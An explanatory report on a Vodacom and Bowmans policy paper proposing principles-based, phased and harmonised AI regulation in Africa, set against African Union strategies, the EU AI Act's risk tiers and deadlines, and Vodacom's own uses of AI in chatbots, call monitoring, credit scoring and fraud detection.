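# The Vodacom and Bowmans policy paper on regulating AI in Africa

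## What was published, by whom, and what the terms mean

By 21 October 2026 the telecommunications company Vodacom Group and the law firm Bowmans had published a joint policy paper, *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Africa: A Principles-based Framework for Responsible Regulation*. According to the announcement that Gibson carried in *AI governance in Africa must reflect the continent's realities* (2026), the two firms argue that companies are adopting AI in Africa faster than some governments can regulate it, and that regulation should fit the continent's economic, social and technological conditions. They accept that foreign laws offer lessons, but want African countries to take a larger part in shaping the rules. They propose phasing in duties as public institutions become able to handle them. They also want countries to agree on common principles, terms and risk categories, so that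 a company working in several markets does not face different duties in each.

Few African governments had a national AI policy at the time. DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa's Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives Egypt, Rwanda, Mauritius and Zambia as examples of those that did. South Africa, Vodacom's home market, was rewriting its draft policy. The government had published the draft on 10 April 2026 and withdrawn it on 26 April, as Whitehead recounts in *South Africa's AI policy reset is a chance to build the rules* (2026).

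### The two firms

Vodacom runs mobile networks and, increasingly, financial services. The British company Vodafone owns 65.1% of it, according to Vodacom's *Investor relations* page, and the rest trades on the Johannesburg stock exchange. Its eight markets are South Africa, Egypt, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Lesotho, Mozambique, Tanzania, Kenya and Ethiopia. In November 2026 it reported 250 million customers, 108 million of whom used its financial services, according to Mawson's *Vodacom hits 250m subscribers as earnings climb 26%* (2026). Financial services brought in R15.9 billion of the group's R102.5 billion revenue in the six months to September. Revenue from these services was 99% higher than a year before, mostly because Vodacom added Safaricom's accounts to its own. Without that change, it grew 19.2%.

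Safaricom is the Kenyan operator behind M-Pesa, the best-known African mobile-money service. Mobile money lets people hold, send and borrow money through a phone account without dealing with a bank themselves. Through Safaricom, Vodacom reaches Kenya and Ethiopia. Vodacom raised its stake in Safaricom from 35% to 55% on 30 June 2026, as Odendaal reported in *Vodacom reports growth as Safaricom acquisition unlocks a new phase* (2026). Kenya's High Court has since declared the government's sale of a 15% stake to Vodacom void, partly because of insufficient public participation and the national-security implications of foreign control. An appeal is under way, and Vodacom remains the registered owner for now, according to Mawson. If the ruling stood, Vodacom's share would drop to 40%.

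In South Africa, Vodacom offers payments, insurance and a loan marketplace through the VodaPay app. Vodafone (2026) noted good demand for the app in its annual report. Vodacom would therefore have to obey AI rules for finance itself.

Bowmans is a commercial law firm with more than 650 lawyers. Its clients include multinationals, banks, investment funds, state-owned enterprises and governments, according to the firm's profile in Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026). It has nine offices across Kenya, Mauritius, Namibia, South Africa, Tanzania and Zambia, and Bowmans' *Our African Footprint* also lists allied firms in Ethiopia and Nigeria. On AI, its lawyers advise on company strategy and policy, procurement, contracts, workplace use, dealings with regulators and disputes. New AI rules create work for such a practice whether they are strict or mild, so its interest in the outcome is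 less clear than Vodacom's.

Each firm had one spokesperson for the paper. Ayman Essam is Vodacom Group's chief external affairs officer, a role that includes relations with governments and regulators. Kate Paterson is a partner at Bowmans. Chambers, a directory that ranks lawyers, lists her under administrative and public law and describes her as often advising public bodies.

### What a company policy paper can do

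A company policy paper is advocacy and does not legally bind anyone, including the company itself. Vodacom and Bowmans address theirs to governments and regulators, who may adopt its ideas, borrow its wording or ignore it.

Even a government's policy is usually not law. Coelho, Ramages and colleagues (2026), who are Bowmans lawyers, pointed out in *South Africa's Draft National Artificial Intelligence Policy published for public comment* that the draft released in April was not binding and only indicated the government's approach. Before a company can be fined for breaching a duty based on such a policy, parliament normally has to pass a bill, and a minister often has to issue further regulations. A private firm's paper is further still from being law.

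It can still have an effect, particularly where officials have not settled on a text, and detail seems to help. Webber Wentzel's *Draft national AI policy*, a law firm's guide for companies that wanted to comment on the South African draft, predicted that submissions that concretely defined high-risk uses in each sector would have more influence than generic objections.

Bowmans also has a connection to the South African policy process apart from the paper. Solly Malatsi, the minister of communications and digital technologies, appointed the firm's technology specialist Heather Irvine to the independent panel that reviews the national policy during drafting, as AfricaBusiness.com reported in *Bowmans Joins South African AI Association Advisory Board to Support Responsible AI* (2026). The appointment is relevant to judging how much influence the firms' ideas have, but it gives the paper no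 official standing, and Irvine was not one of the paper's two spokespeople.

### Governance, regulation and four approaches to it

AI governance means all the ways people steer AI, from laws and national strategies to technical standards and a company's internal rules. AI regulation is the legally binding part. Rachel Adams makes the same distinction in the Global Center on AI Governance's *What is AI Governance?*, and adds that strategies and policies tend to set out national aspirations, not binding provisions.

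The title of the Vodacom and Bowmans paper uses both "governance" and "regulation", which are not interchangeable. A lender that adopts an ethics code and sets up a committee to oversee its loan-decision software has improved its AI governance, but this gives a rejected applicant no new grounds for complaining to a regulator. A company's call for better governance therefore leaves open how much of it the company would put into law.

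The lender is a good case for testing the different kinds of regulation. Suppose it offers small loans by phone. A market trader with no payslips applies, and within seconds a model scores her on her mobile-money history, airtime purchases and how she repaid earlier loans. The lender then pays out or refuses, and no employee looks at the application.

Under **principles-based regulation**, the law sets the outcome and largely leaves the lender to decide how to achieve it. It might require the lender to treat applicants fairly and explain refusals in terms they can understand. To comply, the lender could compare refusal rates for women and men, remove data that act as a stand-in for ethnicity, or have staff review complaints. Michalsons, a South African law firm, favours "agile, principle-based laws couched in plain language", partly because the technology is advanced and keeps changing. This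 argument has some merit, since a duty of fairness won't go out of date as a specific statutory test for bias may within a couple of years. However, the lender can't be sure in advance that it has done enough, and may find out only afterwards that the regulator thinks its steps inadequate. The regulator also needs staff who can analyse a scoring model and argue about it.

**Risk-based regulation** makes the rules stricter as the possible harm grows. Our lender may also run a chatbot that reminds customers when a payment is due. It would have few duties for the chatbot, perhaps only to make clear to customers that they are talking to a machine. A wrong refusal of credit can leave the trader without stock for a season, so a risk-based law is likely to treat the loan model as a high-risk use, as the European Union's AI Act does for models that assess people's creditworthiness. The lender would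 then typically have to check the quality of its data, write technical documentation, keep logs and give a trained employee the power to overrule the model. It would have to do much of this before the first customer applies. The lender has a clearer idea of its obligations than it would under a bare duty of fairness, but those obligations depend heavily on the list of high-risk uses. A harmful use that the drafters failed to foresee is regulated lightly until somebody amends the list.

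**Phased regulation** introduces requirements in stages. In the first year the lender might only have to register its model and tell applicants that software scored them. Testing for unequal treatment could follow in the second year and an outside audit in the third. The withdrawn South African draft had a similar calendar. According to Webber Wentzel, the government would finish the policy and begin on guidelines in 2025/26, then apply requirements to high-risk uses in 2026/27. A government can instead tie each stage to the readiness of the regulator. Essam seems to lean towards this in the announcement, where he said regulatory approaches "should evolve alongside institutional capacity and technological development". With a fixed date, the lender can budget for the audit and the trader knows when her protection starts. If the date depends on readiness, someone has to judge when the regulator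 is ready, and the audit may never happen if the regulator never gets the staff.

Under **light-touch regulation**, a government adds few binding duties and relies on guidelines, existing laws and the regulators that already oversee each sector. The lender would still be subject to laws such as South Africa's National Credit Act, which entitles a refused applicant to ask for the main reason in writing, and its Protection of Personal Information Act, which restricts decisions about creditworthiness that rest solely on automated processing. A light-touch government would leave the loan model to statutes like these and perhaps publish voluntary advice on testing. The United States is the usual example at national level. The International Institute of Communications' *Responsible AI is a Strategic Imperative for Africa* says the country has no comprehensive federal AI law, that separate agencies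 oversee AI in healthcare, finance and transport, and that several states have passed their own rules. The institute considers this approach arguably flexible, but also fragmented and inconsistent.

"Lighter" is easy to confuse with "light-touch". Van Rooyen (2026), in *Vodacom pitches a lighter AI rulebook as Pretoria redraws its policy*, compared the paper with the European Union's rules. A framework can be lighter than those rules and still contain many binding duties. Neither Essam nor Paterson used the phrase "light-touch" in the announcement.

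Governments can combine these approaches because they determine different things: how a duty is worded, which uses it covers, when it starts, and how many new duties there are. A country could require fairness from every lender, require testing only where a model decides on credit, start the testing in the second year, and leave enforcement to its existing credit regulator. But some combinations are hard to reconcile, such as a light-touch approach and a long list of strict duties for high-risk uses.

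The South African draft mixed several regulatory approaches. Werksmans, another law firm, found in it a risk-based scheme that borrowed openly from the European Act, six principles, and provision for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. In February, Baker McKenzie's *South African AI policy moves towards approval* (2026) had reported that the government would work through existing sector regulators rather than a single new one. The draft published in April kept a role for existing regulators but, as Bowmans noted, also proposed an AI Regulatory Authority and several other new bodies. Vodacom and Bowmans also mix approaches. They put principles in their paper's title, and in the announcement they also ask for shared risk classifications and a phased start.

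### What the African Union and the regional blocs can impose

The firms want common rules across borders, but Africa has no body that can legislate for the whole continent as the European Union does for its member states.

The African Union, which has 55 member states, can adopt strategies and treaties, and its founding treaty allows sanctions against a member that defies its decisions. But its treaties bind only the states that ratify them, and it has no parliament that can make law for companies in its member states. The Union adopted a convention on cyber security and personal data in 2014, but it came into force only in 2023, once fifteen states had ratified it. The Union's Continental AI Strategy of July 2024 is not a treaty, and a government that does nothing in response breaks no obligation. DLA Piper calls it a "call to action" to member states.

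Regional economic communities are blocs of African states that coordinate trade and policy, and what they can impose depends on their own treaties:

- The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) can adopt regulations that apply directly in its member states, and directives that fix a result and leave each state to legislate for it.
- The East African Community (EAC) has a legislative assembly, and on matters within the community's treaty its laws take precedence over national ones, once the heads of state have assented.
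- The Southern African Development Community (SADC) works mainly through protocols, which bind the states that join them, and through model laws, which any parliament may copy, alter or ignore.

These are formal powers, and a bloc has limited means of forcing a slow government to comply. The differences would still matter to the phone lender. An ECOWAS regulation on credit models could bind it in Ghana without a vote in Ghana's parliament. A SADC protocol would bind it in Lesotho only after Lesotho had joined the protocol and given it effect in national law.

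None of Vodacom's eight markets belongs to ECOWAS. Kenya, Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of Congo are in the EAC. Five of the eight (South Africa, Lesotho, Mozambique, Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of Congo) are in SADC, where common rules depend most on each government's consent.

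## African Union plans and the European AI Act, 2018 to 2026

African governments first addressed AI through national plans, and laws have been slow to follow. Mauritius published the first plan in 2018, with goals for manufacturing, healthcare, farming, financial technology, and port and shipping management. According to the annex of the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), five more countries had a stand-alone strategy by July 2024: Algeria and Egypt from 2021, and Benin, Rwanda and Senegal from 2023. Kenya, South Africa and Uganda had dealt with AI alongside other new technologies such as blockchain.

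Sources differ on these dates. The OECD's case study *AI governance in Africa* dates Egypt's strategy to 2020, Rwanda's to 2022 and Algeria's to 2024, and adds one for Tunisia in 2022. Some of the disagreement probably arises because countries can draft, approve and publish a strategy in different years. For example, the OECD lists Ghana's strategy under 2023, but Ugwumba (2026), writing on the University of Oxford's law blog, reports that the cabinet approved it only in February 2026.

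Most of these early documents were about building an industry. Algeria planned a centre of excellence for research and training, Benin planned a national data infrastructure, and Egypt planned to support start-ups. Rwanda wanted to become Africa's AI laboratory. Several also mentioned ethics or governance.

### The Continental AI Strategy of July 2024

The African Union took five years to produce its own AI plan. In 2019 its ministers for communications, meeting in Sharm El Sheikh, asked for a working group to study a common African position on AI. The group first met in February 2021, with Egypt as chair. Little happened in public for more than a year after that. Most of the work on the final text took place between April and July 2024, and the Union's Executive Council adopted it in Accra at its session on 18 and 19 July.

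The Union was in a hurry because the United Nations was negotiating its Global Digital Compact, a statement of shared commitments on digital technology, and the Union wanted a position to bring to the talks. Yilma and Wodajo (2025), in *Strategy as Governance*, quote Moussa Faki Mahamat, then chair of the Union's Commission, telling the Council that the strategy and a companion document would serve as "advocacy instruments" in those negotiations. They conclude that governing AI within Africa was not the main purpose. The speech is good evidence of the motive, but the strategy goes well beyond what a negotiator would need, with a timetable to 2030 and a long list of institutions for member states to build.

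The strategy has five aims: to use AI for development, to reduce its risks, to build up infrastructure, data and skills, to cooperate within and beyond Africa, and to attract investment. It lists fifteen areas of action under these aims, starting with governance and regulation.

The Union asks each member state to write a national strategy, train and keep AI specialists, declare AI a national priority and fund it domestically, support start-ups, and develop "innovative and agile" regulatory instruments for the safety and security problems of advanced systems. The chapter on governance suggests that governments first enforce their existing laws on data protection, consumer protection, competition and cybersecurity, and amend them where AI causes harms they don't cover. Governments should then look for gaps, such as protection for gig workers, standards for the AI that public bodies buy, and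 approval of AI as a medical device. They should base the national strategy on open public consultation. The Union also wants independent bodies that can enforce standards and give people redress, and public registers of AI systems in use. A market trader applying for a phone loan could use such a register to learn that a model scores applicants, whom it affects and where to complain.

The Union also gave itself the tasks of writing a five-year implementation plan, setting up an advisory board and a regional ethics board, and drafting model AI regulation and legislation that countries could adapt. Yilma and Wodajo complain that the strategy contains no clear path from plans to laws. They seem right about the timetable, which sets no deadline for legislation, but the promise of model laws is at least a first step.

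The strategy's own text sets out these stages:

- 2024 was for preparation.
- Phase 1, in 2025 and 2026, is for governance frameworks, national strategies, fundraising and training officials.
- 2027 is for a review, although some press reports have Phase II starting then.
- Phase II starts in 2028 and is for the core projects, with 2030 as the end date.

### What had happened by December 2026

Phase 1 ends in less than a month and has produced many documents. The Union's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, followed the strategy with a roadmap, *Regulation and Responsible Adoption of AI for Africa* (2025). Yilma and Wodajo found that its recommendations on governance were only high-level. In the same year, almost every member state signed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which endorses an African scientific panel on AI.

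National plans also multiplied. Nigeria published a strategy in September 2025, and Zimbabwe launched one on 14 March 2026. *Libya Adopts AI Ethics Charter and Launches National AI Strategy 2026–2030* (Whitehead, 2026) reported Libya's in June. Kenya has a strategy for 2025 to 2030 and a roadmap for carrying it out. These documents set a target of more than 100,000 km of optic fibre by 2027 (Williams, 2026, *Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda publish national AI plans*). Gabon was still finalising its strategy at the end of November (Whitehead, 2026, *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030*).

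A few governments have gone beyond planning. Rwanda approved a national AI agency in June 2026 (Whitehead, 2026, *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency*). In November, the East African Community's ministers had a draft regional AI strategy to consider (Whitehead, 2026, *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy*). A strategy would not have the force of the Community's laws.

African states have mainly struggled to carry out their plans. *Bridging the Gap* introduces an index published in July 2026 by Lawyers Hub, a Kenyan law and technology organisation, for which 97 fellows scored 54 African states on 80 indicators each. Every region did best on strategy and vision and worst on implementation and impact. Protected budgets and independent oversight bodies were rare. The scores rest on the fellows' judgement, so small differences between countries may mean little, but a pattern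 that holds in every region is harder to dismiss. Officials and experts from 12 African countries described similar problems at a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026 that the OECD helped organise. They said regulators often had a relevant mandate but few staff able to assess an AI system.

Ugwumba argues that strategies organised around "development" cannot take the place of regulation, and that relying on them lets companies help write the rules that will govern them. This is a reason to ask who drafts the laws that follow the strategies, but it doesn't show that any particular company's proposal is bad.

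### The tiers of the European AI Act

The European Union also began with a strategy, in 2018, but had a law six years later. The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, about two weeks after the African Union adopted its plan. The Act sorts AI systems into four tiers by risk.

The Act prohibits uses in its highest risk tier, including scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, manipulating people into harmful decisions, building facial-recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately, and inferring workers' or pupils' emotions except for medical or safety reasons. The Act originally contained eight prohibitions. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added two, against systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

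High-risk systems are legal but carry the heaviest duties. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that European law already regulates, such as a medical device or a lift, or because its use is on a list covering areas such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, hiring, policing, migration, the courts, and access to essential services, including credit. A provider can claim an exemption for a listed system that only does something minor, such as tidying up documents, but never for one that profiles individuals. The phone lender's scoring model would therefore not qualify.

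The next tier imposes transparency duties. A company must design a chatbot so that users know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must generally disclose that it is artificial, and providers must mark synthetic images, sound, video and text in a form that software can detect. High-risk systems can be subject to these duties as well as their own.

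All other AI, such as spam filters, counts as minimal risk, and the Act imposes almost no duties for it. Companies that provide or use AI must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of it. Until the 2026 amendment softened this duty, they had to ensure a sufficient level of understanding.

General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have separate rules because one model can serve thousands of uses. The developer must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft or tampering. Under the Act, a model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than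 10²⁵ arithmetical operations. A lender that builds a payment-reminder chatbot on another company's model would not usually have any of these duties.

### What the provider of a high-risk system must do

The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, from the deployer, who uses it. A lender that builds its own credit model for use in the EU is both. As provider it would have to:

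1. Work out whether the system is high-risk. If it claims the exemption for minor tasks, it must write down why and still register the system.
2. Set up a process for finding and reducing risks that runs for as long as the system is in use, and a quality-management system for the company's own procedures.
3. Check the data used for training and testing. They must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the provider must look for bias. A model trained mostly on people with salaries may misjudge a trader whose income rises and falls with the season.
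4. Write technical documentation and build in automatic logs, so that someone can later trace how the system behaved.
5. Design the system so that people can understand its output, overrule it and stop it, and give deployers usable instructions. It must also be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose.
6. Carry out a conformity assessment, which is a formal check against these requirements. For a credit model the provider does this itself. Some biometric systems and many regulated products need an outside body.
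7. Sign a declaration of conformity, attach the CE mark that European regulated products carry, and register the system in an EU database.
8. Monitor the system after release, correct faults and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years.

According to the law firm Steptoe, providers still need a monitoring plan under the amendment, but the European Commission no longer has to impose a binding template. It will instead issue guidance that includes a template by 2 September 2027.

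The credit model would thus reach customers without outside approval. The Act requires a file that a regulator can demand and a signature from a company that will be liable if the file is wrong. As deployer, the lender would also have to assess the model's effect on applicants' fundamental rights before using it, tell applicants that it is in use, and explain its role in a refusal if the applicant asks.

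### Penalties and dates

The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, including breaches of the high-risk duties, the maximum is €15 million or 3%. For giving authorities incorrect or misleading information, it is €7.5 million or 1%. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures. The Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3%.

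The AI Act's duties start in stages, and in 2026 the EU delayed some of the most important ones. The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the duties for high-risk systems would have begun.

| Duties | Original date | Date as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First eight prohibitions; staff understanding of AI | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
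| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency duties for new systems | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marking by systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Two new prohibitions | None | 2 December 2026 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox per member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk uses on the list, including credit and hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
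| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Cooley, a law firm that compared the old and new timetables, attributes the change to pressure from companies and member states. The technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late. The recitals of the amending law also cite the late standards, and add that member states had been slow to set up national supervisory bodies. So the EU, with far more money and staff than most African regulators, was not ready to apply its own high-risk rules on time. It kept the duties largely intact but gave companies new fixed dates.

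### How the Act reaches African companies

The European AI Act applies to any provider that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU.

A Kenyan company that sold an employer in Spain software for screening job applications would be the provider of a high-risk system and would have to complete all the steps above by December 2027. It would also have to appoint, in writing, a representative in the EU to hold the documents and answer the authorities. The Act would also cover a Ghanaian company that kept its software in Accra and sent a Dutch client only a ranked list of candidates, because the client would use that list in the EU.

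A phone lender that scores a trader in Nairobi for a loan there is outside the European AI Act. None of Vodacom's eight markets is in the EU, so its lending in them would normally be outside the Act too. European regulators might struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in Europe. But an EU importer must check that the required assessment, documents and CE mark are in place before selling a high-risk system, so an African supplier without them may lose the customer.

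### What African drafters have borrowed

Ethiopia is the clearest documented case. Its AI Institute drafted an AI Development and Regulation Proclamation in 2025, which Yilma and Wodajo found largely similar to the European Act in approach. The bill sorts systems by risk and prohibits some outright, but it sets a series of criminal sanctions where the Act relies mainly on fines. The regulator would be the Institute itself, which under a 2022 regulation also develops and sells AI products. Putting European-style risk tiers under a regulator with a commercial interest in the market seems likely to cause trouble.

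The Continental AI Strategy borrows in more general terms. It recommends "risk-based regulations" at national and regional levels and names three foreign models that African governance will consider: the European Act, a Canadian AI and data act, and a British AI regulation. Yilma and Wodajo point out that Canada had not enacted its bill and that Britain had not formally introduced one. The European Act was therefore the only one of the three that drafters could consult as enacted law, which probably explains much of its influence.

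Other borrowings from the Act are smaller. Kenya's AI Bill, which reached the Senate in February 2026, covers "providers, deployers, and users", according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Bill, including testing requirements was introduced to Senate*. The first two are categories in the Act. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, lists Angola, Egypt, Kenya and Morocco as having taken similar stances to the EU, but this is a loose description because it covers strategies and policy frameworks as well as regulation. Yilma and Wodajo expect more borrowing because the African Union has not offered a clear vision of its own, and they fear that the imported rules may suit African conditions badly.

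### How many strategies, and how many laws

The OECD's table, based on information available in April 2026, lists 17 African countries that had adopted a national AI strategy. It also lists one of them, Lesotho, among countries still developing theirs, so the count could be 16. In July 2026, Lawyers Hub counted about 15 states that had adopted a formal framework and 24 more that were drafting one. On either count, most African countries still have not adopted a strategy.

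No African country appears to have a comprehensive, binding AI law. Yilma and Wodajo found none in 2025. In June 2026, allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa*, by Yilma and Grace Mutung'u, described the Kenyan and Ethiopian texts as drafts, and Buza and Taha (2026) reported in August that Nigeria had not enacted a stand-alone AI law. These sources would not cover a law passed since August, and a looser definition would change the answer. For example, Ethiopia's 2022 regulation is binding and gives the country's AI Institute some power over private research, but it doesn't set out general duties for companies that use AI.

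Data-protection, consumer and credit laws still apply to African companies' use of AI, but their coverage is limited. The Global Index on Responsible AI 2026 found that no legal framework covered 79.5% of its AI governance indicators in Africa, as reported in Le360's *Africa's AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026).

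## Vodacom's earlier policy proposals and its own use of AI

Vodacom was asking African governments for common rules on data four years before the October 2026 paper on AI. In August 2022, it launched *Enabling policy frameworks for digital and data services* with AUDA-NEPAD, the African Union's development agency. The paper focuses on the SADC region and mostly on how a company can lawfully move data from one country to another.

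### The 2022 paper on data flows

Vodacom and the agency identified three obstacles. Some governments require companies to keep certain data inside the country, a rule known as data localisation. Others let personal data leave only for places with adequate protection, but several of them, including South Africa at the time, had not said which places qualified. Data-protection laws also differed in their terms and standards, so a company had to work out its duties again in each market.

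They offered governments three remedies, which could be combined:

- Countries could agree on regional policies under the African Continental Free Trade Area. Regulators and companies would together design a certificate for cloud providers that the whole region accepts.
- A few willing countries could sign a trade agreement on data, as Australia and Singapore had done.
- Individual countries could reform their own laws, using SADC's model law on data protection as a guide.

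The most concrete example was Eswatini's 2020 data-protection bill, which treated any country that had adopted the SADC model law as adequate for data transfers, as long as the transfer was necessary and did not disproportionately harm the person concerned. Such a rule saves a small regulator from examining foreign laws one by one.

The paper's advice to individual countries clearly reflects Vodacom's own business. The Democratic Republic of Congo, one of Vodacom's markets, had a data-protection bill before parliament. The paper warned against separate data rules for each sector, because complying with them would be costly for a telecoms company that also offers mobile money. Tanzania's central bank required mobile-money operators to have a data centre in the country, and the paper urged Tanzania to consider the downsides of such localisation. But the paper also recommended an independent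 data-protection authority for the Congo and a comprehensive data-protection law for Mozambique, which would have meant more regulation for Vodacom.

The economic case is weaker than the legal analysis. One of its main claims, that open data flows could add up to 2.6% to South Africa's GDP, comes from a study by the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. The figure is an upper estimate of the gains from internet-connected devices.

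According to a notice at the front, the law firm Cliffe Dekker Hofmeyr prepared the document for Vodacom, which owns the copyright. The African Union's agency therefore put its name to a text that Vodacom had commissioned. The launch panel had speakers from Amazon's cloud business, Vodafone, Ghana's data-protection commission and the agency itself, according to AUDA-NEPAD's *Enabling Digital and Data Services for Expanded Economic Growth and Development*. Vodacom has worked with other public bodies in the same way. Its *Let's get Africa connected* lists a paper on mobile money with the United Nations Development Programme and one on food security with the UN Capital Development Fund.

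### From data to AI

Vodacom applied much of this thinking to AI in 2024. On 28 August, less than a month after the European AI Act came into force, the South African news site TechCentral published *Why Africa needs to take its own approach to responsible AI* by Mosa Thekiso, then Vodacom Group's acting managing executive for regulatory and public policy. Thekiso accepted that Africa could look to the EU for good practice, but argued that AI governance was still too new everywhere to copy, and that African countries differed in their values, development goals and regulatory systems. She wanted them to develop a "unified stance" and "frictionless cross-border mechanisms".

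Thekiso also called for AI regulation to prioritize human rights, transparency in AI decisions, privacy and cybersecurity. She argued that countries with weak data-protection rules should strengthen them first, because AI models depend on data. She added that a local AI industry would be easier to hold accountable than foreign companies.

Vodacom's chief executive wrote the next article, *How Africa Can Turn the AI Wave into Inclusive Growth* (Joosub, 2026), published on 9 March. He asked the African Union, SADC, ECOWAS and other bodies to harmonise regulation across the continent. Despite the title, his specific requests were mostly about telecoms: predictable spectrum licensing, support for sharing infrastructure, and fewer administrative barriers to building networks. He also wanted policies that support cloud and data platforms. He proposed no particular safeguards for people affected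 by AI systems.

In July, Ayman Essam, who later spoke for the October paper, met Lerato Mataboge, the African Union's commissioner for infrastructure and energy. They discussed digital infrastructure and AI, according to Telecompaper's *Vodacom Group and African Union Commission discuss developing digital infrastructure and AI*. Companies that build networks routinely meet infrastructure officials, and there is no sign that Essam and Mataboge agreed on any AI rules.

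Much of the October announcement therefore repeated earlier proposals. Vodacom had been asking for standard terminology, regional cooperation, easier data flows and a role for companies in designing rules since 2022, and for a distinct African approach to AI since 2024. Human rights and transparency had also appeared in Thekiso's article.

The announcement made two new proposals, which were to adopt a common classification of AI risks and to phase in regulation as institutions develop. Thekiso had already suggested a simple form of phasing by advising that regulation start with data protection. These two proposals would affect Vodacom most directly, because they would help determine which of its systems carry strict duties and when those duties start. The named partner also changed. In 2022 a law firm drafted the text and a public agency shared the credit, but in 2026 the law firm was the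 named partner.

### Where Vodacom uses AI

Vodacom's customer service chatbot, TOBi, began as a text-message service that searched for keywords. *How Vodacom is adopting GenAI* (Hinchcliffe, 2025) reported that its successor, SuperTOBi, uses generative AI to work out what customers want. By October 2026 the group was also working on AI agents for customer service, according to TechCentral's *Vodacom's Mohamed Sami on the agentic future* (2026). A risk-based law would probably require Vodacom to tell customers that they are dealing with a machine. If an agent could also change a contract or cut off a service, lawmakers might add a right to reach a person.

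Vodacom's call centre could face stricter rules than the chatbot. AI software there transcribes and summarises calls and checks whether the employee covered everything required for that type of call. Staff used to listen to a sample of calls, but Hinchcliffe reported that the software now covers the whole centre. The European Act classifies systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance as high-risk. A similar African law could require Vodacom to tell its staff about the software, test it for errors with different accents and languages, and have a trained person review the results.

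The market trader's phone loan closely resembles Fuliza, an overdraft service that Vodacom's Kenyan subsidiary, Safaricom, already runs. Fuliza lets M-Pesa customers complete a payment when their balance is too low, and they repay when money next comes into the account. According to People Daily's *How Safaricom sets Fuliza limits*, Fuliza had 17.7 million users in the 2026 financial year and paid out 1.47 trillion shillings, 49.3% more than the year before. Some customers have complained that their limits stagnate or fall. Safaricom responds that it reviews limits entirely by automated scoring.

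The scores draw on customers' M-Pesa transactions, and Safaricom plans to lend to businesses on the same basis, as TechCabal's *M-PESA's next act begins where banks still fall short* reported. If an African law followed the European one, an AI model that scored borrowers this way would be high-risk and subject to duties such as bias checks and human oversight. But a law limited to AI might not cover automated scoring that uses a fixed formula, even though a wrong refusal would hurt the trader just as much.

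Transparency is a problem across the industry. African Business' *Banks and fintechs drive surge in AI-approved loans* (2025) describes digital lenders whose models use phone habits, personal messages and social-media activity, often without borrowers understanding this. The article covers African digital lending in general and is not evidence that Safaricom uses such data. It also describes how borrowers benefit, since people without collateral or a credit history can get a loan in minutes.

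**Fraud checks.** Joosub described software that maps M-Pesa payments in Kenya in real time to find suspicious patterns. It helps protect more than 37 million customers from crimes such as SIM-swap fraud, in which a criminal takes over someone's phone number. The European Act excludes financial fraud detection from its high-risk category for credit scoring, and an African law might do the same. The exclusion is reasonable because detailed disclosure could help criminals avoid detection. But a false alarm that froze the trader's account could stop her from buying stock. A moderate law could require Vodacom to record alerts, measure how often they are wrong and give customers a quick appeal, without making it publish how the software works.

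In October 2025 Vodacom joined other operators, including MTN, Orange and Airtel, and African AI organisations in a project to train language models on African languages and local data. GSMA (2025) says Africans speak more than 2,000 languages, few of which digital systems support. The partners planned working groups on data, computing power, talent and policy. Vodacom has also started to add Zulu to its chatbot TOBi, according to a customer story by its supplier Microsoft. A law could require developers of African-language models to document their training data and respect copyright. It could also require Vodacom to test a service in each language it offers, since a chatbot that works well in English may give a Zulu speaker wrong information about her account.

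Vodacom announced a multi-year agreement with Google Cloud on 25 November 2025, under which it will combine its main data platforms on Google's cloud and use Google's models, including Gemini, across the business. Google Cloud (2025) lists network performance, customer care, fraud detection and new financial services among the uses. Vodacom will therefore often build on a model that it did not train. A risk-based law would have to divide the duties between the two companies. Google could document the model and its limits, while Vodacom would test the finished service and answer to customers. Data-protection law would also restrict which customer data Vodacom could move to servers abroad.

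### Vodacom's interests and expertise

Differences between countries' rules already cost Vodacom money. Mohamed Sami, its chief information officer, says in CIO South Africa's *Mohamed Sami explains why Vodacom builds AI twice* that the group builds its AI platforms to run either in a public cloud or entirely on its own premises. South Africa and Kenya allow public clouds more readily, while Ethiopia and Egypt are stricter. His account is probably the best evidence for the company's complaint about fragmented regulation, but it mostly concerns rules on where companies may store and process data. Conflicting AI laws are still mainly a future cost.

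Common rules would let Vodacom design a system once and use it in several markets, and free data flows would make shared cloud platforms cheaper to run. Vodacom would also save money if strict duties covered fewer of its systems or started later. Its lending business gives it a large interest in narrower or later duties. In May 2026 Joosub said that control of Safaricom would help speed up the expansion of M-Pesa's payments and lending beyond its most mature markets, according to Press Portal's *Vodacom Strengthens African Financial Services Strategy Through Increased Safaricom Stake* (2026). If the duties on credit scoring started late, a lender could save on testing and staff, but borrowers would go without the protection in the meantime.

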